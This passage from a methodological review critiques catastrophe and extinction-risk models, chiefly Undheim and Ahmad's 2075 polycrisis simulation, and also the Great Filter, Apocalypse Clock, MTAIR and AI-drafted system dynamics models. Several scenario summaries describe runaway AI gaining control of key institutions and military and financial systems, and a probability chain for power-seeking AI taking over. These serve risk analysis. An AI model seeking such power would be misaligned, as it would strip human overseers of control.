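| Growth and collapse | High positive 2030–50, high negative 2050–75 | 510 | Immediate fall, then recovery, probably by 2075 |
| Climate cataclysm | Medium negative 2040–75, high negative in 2055 | 390 | Drastic effect, with recovery by 2075 |
| Runaway AI | High positive 2050–75 | 850 | Steep rise |
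| Synthetic biology | None | 560 | At or above the normal path |
| World war | High negative 2055–75 | 400 | 80% below the 2025 level in 2070, barely back to it by 2075 |

In every row, the rule leaves the world at least 3.9 times as rich as in 2025, so the falls the authors describe must come from further adjustments. They say they based the shape of a disaster on the Great Depression, with effects that last about a decade and are worst in the first five to seven years, but they don't give the size of the fall they applied in each run.

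### The climate run

The climate run has three phases with fixed start dates. Until 2040 the indicators grow much as before. Warming then passes 2 °C, on its way to 4 °C, and growth slows. In 2055 a global drought destroys half the world's food production, which harms the economy, society and the environment first. GDP falls sharply but recovers by 2075.

The model has no indicator for food, so it represents the lost harvest only as a change in growth rates. In the nuclear winter simulation that cut the world's food calories by about half, 2.5 billion people had no food once trade stopped. Under the 2075 rule, population growth would slow from 2% a year to about 1.4%, and the world would have more than twice as many people in 2075 as in 2025, whereas in the story it has a fifth as many.

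The recovery of GDP is also hard to reconcile with the story. If output only returned to its 2025 level while the population was a fifth of its 2025 size, each survivor in a world without clean water would produce five times as much as a person does today.

### The world war run

All indicators follow their normal growth until the war begins in 2055, when GDP is 2.8 times its 2025 level. Growth then turns negative, and by 2070 mass starvation in a nuclear winter has left GDP 80% below its 2025 level. That is a 93% fall from the peak, or 16% a year for 15 years.

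The general rule can't produce this, since a high negative shock would have left GDP in 2070 at 3.6 times its 2025 level. Undheim and Ahmad entered the 80%, the most dramatic number in the single-disaster runs, as an input by making an exception for this run in their table of growth changes.

The timing of the famine is odd too. In the story, nuclear winter arrives within three months of the war's start, but the starvation that wrecks the economy comes 15 years later. Crop models predict the worst harvests in the third and fourth years after a large nuclear war. A famine in 2070 would fit those models only if the main nuclear exchange came late in the war.

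Between 2070 and 2075, GDP grows fivefold, or 38% a year, and barely regains its 2025 level. Yet Undheim and Ahmad write that governments across the industrialised world collapsed in this period and that severe stagflation (high inflation with little or no growth) followed.

### The AI run

In the simulation run with AI, economic growth stays normal until 2050, which now looks late for AI's effect on growth to begin. From 2050 to 2075, AI raises GDP growth from 3.5% to 5.25% a year, a mild acceleration compared with the explosive growth in GATE.

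Meanwhile, the social indicators grow only half as fast, conflicts between states multiply and most of the gains go to an elite. Attempts to keep AI out of key institutions fail. By 2070, the governing class consists of humans merged with AI, with IQs above 250.

If AI and its allies took all power from everyone else and ran the factories well, it would be a political catastrophe for most people, but GDP would rise. GDP also fails to reflect the catastrophe in the synthetic biology run, which ends with the Earth succumbing to synthetic compounds. GDP stays at or above its normal path in that run because the biotechnology industry earns more than the disasters cost. Undheim and Ahmad admit that they disregard long-term ecological effects here, and that an extinction story can look neutral or even positive "when looking purely at the economic logic".

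### Combining the disasters

The authors then combine the stories in four runs.

| Combined run | What goes wrong | State of the world by 2075 |
|---|---|---|
| AI and synthetic biology | AI makes a 2037 laboratory leak spread exponentially, and a second leak follows in 2067 | Only elites have clean water, and the economy can't support even a shrinking population |
| Climate and AI | The economy shrinks in the 2030s, a drought halves food production in 2050, and elites help AI enter secure networks | Most major governments have collapsed, and population is falling rapidly |
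| Growth and collapse, climate and a governance crisis | Drought in 2050, mass migration from the Global South, and reactor disasters in 2071 | Only a few hundred isolated communities are relatively intact |
| "Monster": all five stories | Competition for minerals leads to a world war over Taiwan in 2055, and elites give AI full access to military and financial systems | Society collapsed in 2071, and only scattered indigenous communities escaped the worst |

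The monster story describes nearly the full chain from AI and economic growth through scarce resources to war and collapse, but the model does not calculate that chain. Slower growth in the model would not postpone the invasion of Taiwan, because the model does not link the invasion to growth.

Undheim and Ahmad calculate the combined runs in three steps. First, they merge the indicators of each dimension into one index from 0 to 1, giving more weight to important indicators, such as GDP in the economic index. Second, they give the indices negative growth rates, with "minimal rebound" until 2075. Third, for the monster run only, they multiply the damage by an interaction multiplier of 1.1 to 1.3.

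The second step matters much more than the third. If an index stands at 100 in 2050 and normally grows by 2% a year, a single disaster that halves its growth leaves it at 128 in 2075. The paper does not list the negative rates for the combined runs, but if the index shrank by 2% a year, it would end at 60. Multiplying the yearly decline by 1.1 would lower that to 57, and multiplying it by 1.3 would lower it to 52. In this example, changing the sign of the growth rate lowers the 2075 value by 68 points, and the multiplier lowers it by at most another 8.

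AI and synthetic biology show this most clearly. Neither pushes GDP below its normal path on its own, but together they produce rapid growth followed by a steep decline. The indices fall because the model defines combined runs as having negative growth. There may be good reasons to expect this pattern, and the story gives one, in which AI speeds up the spread of the leak, but no equation calculates how much faster the leak spreads or how many people it harms.

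The lack of recovery is also an assumption. Undheim and Ahmad report that most of the combined runs had no plausible path to recovery after the disasters struck by mid-century. They contrast this with the Great Depression, which ended within a decade, and say the multiplying risks in their model do "not allow for that".

Timing has a similar effect. The most drastic results came when several disasters struck around 2050, the midpoint of the run. A decline that starts in 2050 has 25 years to accumulate, while one that starts in 2070 has only five. Because there is so little rebound, a decline that began in 2030 should end lower still, but none of the stories puts its main disasters that early. The results may therefore be most drastic around 2050 only because the authors placed most of the disasters there.

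### Two, three, five or seven disasters

The paper gives several answers to its main question.

| Passage | Number of disasters | Stated condition | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract | "Several" | They strike in quick succession around 2050 | Long depression, with no visible recovery within 25 years |
| Abstract | 3–5 | A modest interaction effect | A path towards extinction, "based on economic decline alone" |
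| Start of the discussion | 2 or more | They accumulate or strike in quick succession | Severe impacts begin |
| Discussion of cascading effects | 5–7 | Two simultaneous disasters "simply doubled the damage" | Severe impacts begin |
| Discussion of cascading effects | No number | Disasters affect each other exponentially | The situation changes "dramatically" |
| Conclusion | 2 or more | None | A path towards extinction |

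The interaction rule explains part of the spread. "Simply doubled the damage" most naturally means that two disasters do twice the damage of one, so losses add. Reaching a given level of damage should then take more disasters than if each one made the next worse. In the earlier example of a country losing its capacity to feed and govern itself, failure came at the sixth disaster when losses added and at the third when the damage doubled each time. Those numbers happen to fall within the paper's ranges of five to seven and three to five, respectively. On this reading, the two ranges are compatible, and which one applies depends on how strongly disasters interact, which the study did not measure.

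The outcomes also differ, because "severe impacts" could begin well before a path towards extinction. But this doesn't explain why the abstract and the conclusion give different numbers for the same outcome. The conclusion's "two or more" probably reflects the design of the runs. The combined runs start at two stories and all have negative growth, so decline had to begin at two.

The range of three to five might describe the two largest combinations, one with three stories (growth and collapse, climate, and a governance crisis) and the other with all five, though Undheim and Ahmad don't say so. Finding a threshold would require a series of runs that adds one disaster at a time while everything else stays fixed, and they don't present one.

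It is also unclear what counts as one disaster. The range extends to seven, so it can't refer to the five stories. It could refer to events within them, such as the two laboratory leaks, the drought, the war and the reactor explosions. The synthetic biology story would then contain at least two disasters, the leaks, and a third if its later pandemic counts separately.

The paper's hypothesis tests have similar problems. The paper reports support for the hypothesis that two or more hazards would drastically increase the odds of extinction, but the model contains no probabilities. It reports no support for the hypothesis that extinction would require a "plethora" of hazards, although even the monster run, which combined all five stories, did not reach extinction. That result fits the hypothesis at least as well as it contradicts it. The null hypothesis, that the number of hazards makes no difference,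 was certain to be rejected because combining hazards in the model automatically turns growth into decline.

### From economic decline to extinction

Undheim and Ahmad say they modelled the effect of all these forces on a single indicator, economic growth and decline. Their model has no equation for deaths, and they recommend adding one in future work. "A path towards extinction" therefore means a steep fall in economic indices, which they compare to the falls of historical civilisations.

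That comparison doesn't support a prediction of extinction. None of its historical examples (the Maya, Rome, the British Empire and the Third Reich) ended in the death of the whole population, and Britain stayed rich after losing its empire. A steady percentage decline is also slow. At 2.6% a year, the steeper of the invented rates above, the world economy would take about 175 years to lose 99% of its output, and that would only return it to roughly its 1820 level.

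Mortality can fall during an economic decline. One of the studies the model uses for the Great Depression, by Tapia Granados and Diez Roux (2009), found that American life expectancy rose by several years during the worst of the slump. A depression is therefore a poor guide to mortality in a famine or a nuclear war.

The Great Depression is also a poor guide to recovery. American output fell by nearly 30% in the early 1930s, but the factories, farms and workers were still there, and much of the recovery came from putting them back to work. A nuclear war would destroy many of them. Undheim and Ahmad also cite research on wars between 1970 and 2008, after which foreign investment took an average of 4.5 years to recover (range 1 to 19). Those countries could attract money from a world economy that was still working, but after a world war there might be no outside investors.

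The abstract's more hopeful finding, that the world would recover within 25 years from even a deeply catastrophic single event, depends on the same borrowed pattern and on the choice of dates. In the original growth-and-collapse story, disaster strikes in 2071, too late for any recovery to appear by 2075. The authors moved the start of the decline to 2050 to observe a possible recovery, which gave the world 25 years to recover.

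Borrowing from the Great Depression probably makes recovery from a single nuclear war too easy, whereas the "minimal rebound" rule may make recovery from two milder disasters too hard. Nobody can tell from the model which error is larger. The paper is still useful as a list of interactions to investigate, because it considers technology, climate, war and politics together and its stories suggest specific links between them. For example, a modeller could look for data on whether disaster relief distracts governments from industrial safety.

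### The authors' caveats and their case for simplicity

Undheim and Ahmad state many of these limits themselves. They describe their work as a set of if-then conditions, not a prediction. They say they could not model all the relevant interactions and did not follow the chains of cause and effect, and that governments could intervene at any time. They also acknowledge that the recovery from the Great Depression already included government intervention, so a world without functioning governments might do worse.

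They nevertheless consider the model conservative, because it has no "doomsday" factor that changes everything at once and leaves out interactions with non-financial harm. They expect a full simulation to give far worse results, because more variables would create more ways for disasters to amplify one another. That is possible, but more variables would also add balancing loops, such as people rationing food, changing crops or suing for peace. A model that omits these responses can't show whether its results are too optimistic or too pessimistic.

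The paper rejects a system dynamics model mostly because the results would be hard to interpret. It also suggests that a true simulation might need supercomputers that do not yet exist, and cites an argument that relying too much on known causes can leave planners unprepared for surprises. The concern about interpretation is fair, since World3 has been public for half a century and experts still disagree about which of its assumptions produce the collapse. A growth rate that changes in 2055 is much easier to understand.

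A simple model is easier to check only if readers can see all of it. The published article shows only some of the curves and refers readers to a "data room" for the rest and the raw data, but the link has been replaced by a note that it was removed to preserve anonymity. The authors promise to supply the data, but nobody can reproduce the combined runs from the article alone, because it omits the index weights and the negative growth rates. The need for supercomputers is also doubtful, since World3 ran on the computers of the early 1970s. The bigger obstacle is a lack of evidence about how strongly each domain affects the next.

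Undheim and Ahmad advise against looking for the one "domino" or "tipping point" that would start a catastrophe, because work on a single danger may distract from several others. They prefer a portfolio of measures, especially ones that address causes shared by several risks, and think acting early would be drastically better than acting late. This advice is sensible, but it is not based on the model's runs, none of which includes a policy.

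### Other work from the project

The study was part of a larger project that also used a survey, a board game, interviews and focus groups. *Scenarios 2075* (Undheim, 2023) reports that 145 survey respondents did not consider 2075 a relevant time frame for human extinction, even though the survey included summaries of the five stories, which vividly describe catastrophe by that date. They were, however, strongly concerned about 2225 and beyond. They worried most about technology, particularly the combination of AI and biotechnology.

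Undheim calls the respondents an expert sample, but the recruitment page, the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Stanford Cascading Risk Study*, invited futurists, activists, students and executives as well as scientists. All of them volunteered. Their answers are weak evidence about when extinction might happen, though they show that the project's participants did not share its time frame.

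A related article by Undheim, *In search of better methods for the longitudinal assessment of tech-derived X-risks* (2024), compares five long-running scenario programmes, including those of Shell and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change. It recommends plausible scenarios built on strong data, a theory of how change cascades, and more openness about methods. The 2075 model falls short on all three. It has data for its starting trends but little for its shocks, it assumes cascades without a theory of how they work, and it leaves out numbers readers would need to check it.

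The project also planned a seven-hour role-playing exercise for 25 people, with each hour representing a day. In the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative's *Cascading Polycrisis Showdown 2040*, runaway AI, a severe pandemic, climate collapse, a world war and a stock market crash all occur within days of each other. Participants would work without mobile phones, in teams responsible for health, logistics, communication and other tasks. The model leaves out how people respond to several disasters at once. The exercise could have shown this, but the team does not appear to have published any results.

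No detailed published critique of the 2075 model seems to exist either, nor a later version that adds deaths or causal links. *Polycrisis Core Model v2.5 summary* (Homer-Dixon, 2025) describes another group's later attempt to include such links. Its model combines a very large number of judgements about how each of 11 global systems affects the others. It generates more than 4 million possible states of the world in 2040, of which only three are highly stable. The links are still judgements, but critics can dispute them one at a time, whereas the 2075 model represents all its interactions with one change of sign and one multiplier.

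## How far results depend on modelling choices

In the 2075 study, combined disasters lead to lasting decline mainly because the authors made growth negative; the interaction multiplier adds comparatively little. Choices in other models affect the results just as much. Structural uncertainty is doubt about which variables and links belong in a model, rather than about the numbers. More accurate numbers won't remove it, but a modeller can change one choice, rerun the model and see how much the result changes.

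| Choice | How it can decide a result | How to detect its influence |
|---|---|---|
| Which loops to include | A model without prices shows a shortage that higher prices might have prevented | Switch off each loop in turn, and add plausible missing ones |
| Thresholds | A 9.8% food shortage topples a government if the threshold is 9%, but not if it is 10% | Try a range of thresholds and report where the outcome flips |
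| Probability distributions | Drawing losses from a bell curve almost rules out a rare, enormous loss | Swap the distribution but keep its average |
| Time step and horizon | A yearly step hides a two-month gap in the food supply, and a run to 2075 hides a later recovery | Halve the step and double the horizon |
| Aggregation into one world | Average food per person looks adequate while one region starves | Divide the world into more regions |
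| Rule for combining scores | An average hides a single extreme danger | Apply several rules to the same scores |

A simulation can produce a false crisis if its time step is too long. Suppose a country is 10 million tonnes short of grain, and trade reduces the shortage at a yearly rate of 2.5 times whatever remains. Calculated in very small steps, the shortage falls to 0.8 million tonnes after a year. In a single yearly step, imports total 25 million tonnes and turn the shortage into a surplus of 15 million. The next yearly step produces a shortage of 22.5 million, and the swings keep growing, whereas with half-year steps they die out.

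### Survival times of 60 and 193 years

*Avoiding the Great Filter* (Jiang, Huang and colleagues, 2022) simulates how long civilisation might last before a disaster destroys it. The average time was 60 years for nuclear war and 193 years for climate change. In the simulation, a civilisation counts as destroyed when it can no longer communicate across interstellar distances, which could happen with billions of people still alive.

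In the nuclear model, the yearly chance of destruction depends only on the total explosive power of the world's weapons, *N*. The researchers had no data on this relationship, so they assumed a cubic curve. Their conditions amount to

*f*(*N*) = *c* × (*N*₀ − *N*) × (*N* − *N*\*)²

Here *N*₀ is the arsenal that makes destruction certain, *N*\* is the arsenal that would cause a severe nuclear winter, and *c* makes the total area under the curve equal 1. The yearly chance of destruction is the area under the curve between zero and the present arsenal. Each year, the program changes the arsenal by a small random percentage drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. It then draws another random number to decide whether civilisation survives. The model does not represent crises, false alarms or governments.

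The table shows some of the average survival times, in years.

| Average power of a warhead | Nuclear winter at 100 megatons | At 1,000 megatons | At 10,000 megatons |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 kilotons | 5,001 | 7,717 | 18,636 |
| 600 kilotons | 540 | 972 | 16,121 |
| 1,000 kilotons | 58 | 73 | 11,846 |

The headline figure of 60 years comes from the lowest of 48 results. That result is based on 1,000-kiloton warheads, ten times as powerful as those in the largest war that Xia and colleagues simulated. With 300-kiloton warheads and the same threshold for nuclear winter, civilisation lasts 5,001 years in the simulation.

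The time limit lowers the longest average survival times. The program stops any run that reaches 20,000 years and records its survival time as 20,000 years. If the yearly risk is constant, an average of 18,636 years means that about 87% of runs reached the limit, and that the average without the limit would be roughly 140,000 years.

The printed equations also don't seem to reproduce the table. With a constant arsenal of 12,705 one-megaton warheads and a nuclear winter at 100 megatons, they give an average of about 150 years, while the table lists 58. With 300-kiloton warheads and a nuclear winter at 10,000 megatons, they give about 240 years, while the table lists 18,636. The program probably contains rules that the paper doesn't describe. Jiang and colleagues have published their code, so other researchers could check this.

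In the climate model, the yearly chance that civilisation is destroyed rises in a straight line from zero at 2 °C of warming to 99% at 12 °C. The researchers chose 12 °C because many regions would then be too hot to live in, but they offer no evidence for the straight line. With 3 °C of warming, that line gives a yearly chance of about 10%.

The paper's temperature curve assumes no effective action against warming and reaches 2 °C in 2054. If warming then continued at 0.25 °C per decade, civilisation would last on average another 25 years after that date, or 57 years from the paper's publication. The published figure of 193 years is described as starting from the present, but it fits this estimate better if the count starts in 1880, the first year of the temperature data. Lowering the yearly risk at 12 °C from 99% to 10% would raise the average from 25 years to about 80.

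Jiang and colleagues list three other results beside these averages: 1,754 years for asteroid impacts, 40 for AI and 16 for a pandemic. The AI figure is the time until supercomputers match one estimate of the brain's computing power, and the pandemic figure is the time until an influenza outbreak, so neither is a survival time. The pandemic figure appears to come from treating the share of people an epidemic infects, about 6%, as the yearly chance that one starts. The paper gives no error ranges for any of the five results.

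### Weights and rules in the Apocalypse Clock

Apocalypse Clock scores each of its 23 threats on scale, urgency, acceleration, interdependence, irreversibility and governance failure. The user picks a weighting profile, which sets how much each criterion counts. The program then raises the scores of threats that affect one another and estimates when the scores will cross a threshold, usually near 8.5.

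Suppose a threat is scored on only two criteria, and gets 9 for urgency and 5 for irreversibility. Its overall score is 7 if the criteria have equal weight, and 8 if urgency counts three times as much. If the overall score rises by 0.1 a year, it reaches 8.5 after 15 years with equal weights and after 5 years with the heavier weight on urgency.

The program can combine the threats in four ways. The compensatory rule lets low scores offset high ones, while the maximum rule uses only the highest score. A third rule accounts for the network of links between threats, and the "dynamic cascade" rule lets threats set one another off until enough of them are active. If one threat scores 9.5 and another 5.5, their average of 7.5 is below the threshold, but their maximum is above it.

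The year shown in large type on the page comes from the cascade rule. It is the 90th percentile, the year by which 90% of simulated crossings have happened. Displaying the median instead would give an earlier year without any change to the model. The site describes its method as a "structured heuristic under deep uncertainty" and states that the strength of the links between threats is an assumption.

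Apocalypse Clock has an optional panel of tests, including one that tries many sets of weights, but the tests don't change the year displayed in large type. Visitors would learn more from a range of years across all the profiles and rules than from a single year. Whether a threat ranks near the top under every profile would also be a better guide to priorities than any date.

### Leaving out the loops that restrain a crisis

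A model with reinforcing loops but no balancing ones tends to exaggerate disaster. Suppose AI companies use 100 units of a metal a year, demand grows by 10% a year, and mines can supply at most 200 units. Without prices in the model, a shortage begins after about seven years. Now let the price rise as demand, *D*, approaches the limit, so that buyers use less or switch to other materials:

growth of *D* per year = 0.1 × *D* × (1 − *D*/200)

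Demand now levels off at 200 and never exceeds it. But this equation rules out a shortage just as firmly as the other model guaranteed one. In a more realistic version, buyers would respond to demand from some years earlier, because redesigning a product takes time. With a delay of less than about 3.7 years, demand still levels off smoothly. With a longer delay, it overshoots before settling, and beyond about 16 years it swings up and down indefinitely. The modeller therefore needs evidence about whether and how quickly buyers respond.

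Defensive uses of AI can affect results as much as prices do. If attackers shut down ten power grids a year and each takes a tenth of a year to repair, an average of one grid is out of action at any time. If AI doubles the number of successful attacks but halves the repair time, the average is still one. A model that includes only the extra attacks would give an average of two. Cooperation has similar effects when governments share grain or warn each other about a dangerous AI system.

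One reason modellers leave out such responses is "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to underestimate how hard other people will work to avoid a disaster they can see coming. Modellers can easily turn a warning that something will happen unless people act into a prediction that it will happen. To check for this, a modeller can list who loses from each reinforcing loop and what they could do to stop it.

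### Leaving out events nobody has imagined

Missing links can also make a model too optimistic. Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that people have imagined, and those that nobody has imagined. An analyst who relies on past events will underestimate the total risk. For an imagined catastrophe, the error in expected yearly losses is

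(*π* − 1) × *λ* × *ξ*

where *λ* is its yearly frequency, *ξ* is the average loss, and *π* is the chance that the analyst thinks of it anyway. If a catastrophe has a 1% chance each year and would cost $500 billion, the expected loss is $5 billion a year. An analyst with a 20% chance of thinking of it will, on average, underestimate yearly losses by $4 billion.

As a remedy, Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed stories of catastrophes and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate how likely and costly each would be. The US government already does something similar for terrorism, and has asked insurers to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Keeping the groups separate lets the underwriters give a frightening but implausible story a very low probability. Carpenter and colleagues also want stories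 to include a point where a different action would have prevented the loss, which could help a modeller find missing balancing loops.

The paper supports this proposal with mathematics rather than a trial. Its basic calculation treats the underwriters' estimates as accurate, and an extension assumes that their errors average out to zero. If the underwriters instead put a loss at three times its true value, they are further from the truth than an analyst who ignores that loss. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge that they treat disasters as independent, although real ones can cascade. The method therefore doesn't yet estimate how disasters affect one another, and it can't price losses that nobody has imagined.

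### Uncertainty in a chain of steps

The Modelling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR) project used the software Analytica to build an interactive model based on an argument by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. Carlsmith estimates the risk from power-seeking AI by multiplying six probabilities, including the chance that such AI becomes possible and the chance that it takes over. His numbers give a 5% risk of existential catastrophe. Adding wide uncertainty around each number lowers the median to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean.

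Uncertainty about the chance of each step in a chain can make the overall risk look lower when results are reported as a median, even if the mean is unchanged. If a catastrophe requires two steps and each has a 50% chance, the risk is 25%. If each chance is instead equally likely to be 10% or 90%, independently of the other, the four possible products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. The mean is still 25%, but the median is 9%.

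The effect reverses if safety, rather than catastrophe, requires both steps. The possible risks are then 99%, 91%, 91% and 19%. Their mean is 75%, the same as without the added uncertainty, but the median rises to 91%. Modellers should report both the mean and the median, and check whether their conclusion still holds when the chain consists of the steps needed for safety.

The Analytica model treats its six estimates as independent. If the two steps in the example always had the same probability, either 10% or 90%, the mean risk would be 41% instead of 25%. Steps in a famine model could easily be linked in this way, because a weak government might make both war and poor rationing more likely.

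Users of the Analytica model also decide how much weight to give Carlsmith's chain compared with broader considerations, such as the poor record of past predictions of doom. The final probability depends partly on that choice, much as the year on the Apocalypse Clock depends on its weighting profile.

### Calibration and its limits

Calibration means adjusting a model's parameters until its output matches past data. A model that can't reproduce past data is flawed, but a good fit is only weak evidence that its projections are accurate, because very different models can fit the same data.

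Suppose AI's share of electricity use rises from 1% to 4% in ten years. An exponential curve that grows by 15% a year fits this record, and so does an S-shaped curve that levels off at 20%. The two stay within about 3% of each other during those ten years, but twenty years after that, the exponential curve gives a share of 66% and the S-shaped one 17%. World3's scenarios have the same problem because they hardly diverge before 2020. Models of nuclear famine or global collapse have no past cases to fit.

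Different combinations of parameter values can also fit the same data but give different forecasts. If a population grows by 1% a year, a model with 3% births and 2% deaths fits as well as one with 2% births and 1% deaths. If a crisis then doubles the death rate, the population shrinks by 1% a year in the first model and stays constant in the second. Data on deaths before the crisis would show which model is right, but data on total population would not, because both models produce the same growth.

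*Simulating the end of the world* recommends automatic calibration, in which a program searches for the parameter values that fit best. Hydrologists have largely abandoned calibration by hand because it lets researchers steer a model towards the result they expect. In their model of the Western Roman Empire, Roman and Palmer adjusted all ten parameters by hand until the curves looked right.

An automatic search for parameter values is easier to repeat than manual tuning, but it can't correct a wrong equation, and it may find only one of many sets of values that fit the data well. A modeller can start the search from several points and run the model forward with every set that fits well. Fitting the model to data up to 2000 and checking it against later years is a harder test, but it still doesn't test how the model behaves in a collapse.

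### Varying the inputs and removing couplings

Modellers often test a simulation by changing one input at a time, but this can miss the most important effects. Suppose a country collapses only if a war breaks out while its grain stores are empty. A modeller who starts from peace and full stores will see no collapse after only adding a war or only emptying the stores, and could wrongly conclude that neither matters.

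Global sensitivity analysis varies all the inputs together. Suppose a simulated country collapses only when war coincides with empty food stocks, and each occurs independently in half the runs. The country then collapses in a quarter of the runs. Sobol indices divide the variation in this outcome between its causes. War alone accounts for a third, empty food stocks alone for a third, and the interaction between them for the rest.

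These shares depend on the ranges the modeller chose. If stores are empty in 99% of runs, war alone accounts for 98% of the variation, even though the rule for collapse is unchanged. The analysis also covers only the model's inputs, so it can't reveal links that the model omits.

A modeller can measure the effect of a coupling by removing it and rerunning the model. In the earlier example, a food crisis tripled the chance of war and doubled its deaths, raising expected deaths from 95 million to 520 million. Removing the effect on the chance of war lowers that figure by 330 million, and removing only the effect on the deaths lowers it by 260 million. These reductions total 590 million, more than the 425 million deaths that the crisis added, because many deaths depend on both couplings.

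On its own, the higher chance of war added 165 million deaths, and the deadlier war added 95 million. Averaging the results of adding and removing each coupling gives larger figures, about 248 million and 178 million respectively, which add up to the full increase.

### Rival models and expert estimates

Comparing rival models can reveal disagreements that adjusting a single model would not. In *Human Extinction*, Swanson and Tayman (2025) use population forecasting methods and consider extinction around 2359 plausible. They put it around 2089 if a societal collapse ended all births. Both dates are calculated from births and deaths and do not include a nuclear exchange or a hostile AI.

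*Apocalypse Now?* (2016) uses the "doomsday argument", which uses the number of people born so far to estimate how many are still to be born. It gives humanity an even chance of surviving another 700 years or so. At the assumed 140 million births a year, that is another 98 billion people. If births fell by half, the same number of people would take 1,400 years to be born. Falling births therefore delay extinction in this model, although population forecasters would see them as a step towards it.

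Hydrologists compare rival model structures using toolkits that let them replace one part of a model and keep the rest. With similar toolkits for catastrophe models, researchers could, for example, replace a fixed war date with a hazard rate and leave the food equations unchanged. Any difference in deaths would then come from the change to the war rule.

When data are missing, modellers can use expert estimates, but these may differ enormously. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) uses forecasts from a tournament to derive the yearly risk that an engineered pandemic causes human extinction. The forecasts of superforecasters, people with unusually good records of prediction, imply a risk of 0.00016%, while those of specialists imply 0.02286%, about 140 times as much.

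The two groups disagree on both parts of the estimate. The specialists put the chance of an engineered pandemic at 0.58% a year, about seven times the other group's 0.08%, and the chance that such a pandemic would cause extinction at 3.9%, about twenty times the other group's 0.2%. A modeller should run the two sets of numbers separately, because an average would hide the disagreement and represent neither group.

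### Models built by AI

AI systems can now draft these models, so comparing rival structures takes much less work. Schoenberg, Girard and colleagues (2025), in *How Well Can AI Build SD Models?*, tested 11 language models on causal diagrams, the maps of causes and effects from which system dynamics models start. In 24 tests, the systems had to turn written descriptions into diagrams, with nonsense nouns in the descriptions so that the systems couldn't rely on information from their training data. In another 18 tests, they had to diagram the American Revolution or road rage with a given number of variables or loops.

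The best system, GPT-4.5, passed 92.9% of all the tests. On average, the systems passed about half of the translation tests and two thirds of the others. Of the 66 failures to follow instructions, 40 were diagrams with too few feedback loops. Users who accept such a diagram without checking it could miss loops that restrain a crisis or make it worse.

GPT-4o found every link in the translation tests but gave some the wrong sign. It made this mistake when both quantities fell, as in "the less grain there is, the fewer people there are", where the link is positive because the quantities move in the same direction. One wrong sign turns a balancing loop into a reinforcing one, so a model that should recover from a shock could collapse instead.

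These systems are now old. A later evaluation included 53 tests of causal diagrams. Commercial systems passed 77–89% of them, and the best system that users can run on their own computers passed 77%. The best of these local systems did much worse at correcting errors in models, passing between none and half of the tests.

*BEAMS* (Metcalf and Schoenberg, July 2026) presents a broader set of tests. It covers models with equations as well as diagrams, and tests whether AI can reason about causes and explain a model's behaviour.

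A high score on a translation test shows that a system can correctly represent a link described to it, but the link may not exist in the real world. Systems trained on similar text may share blind spots, so agreement between their models is weaker evidence than agreement between independent research groups. It is safer to ask the systems for several conflicting models of the same famine or war and have people check the evidence for each link where the models differ.
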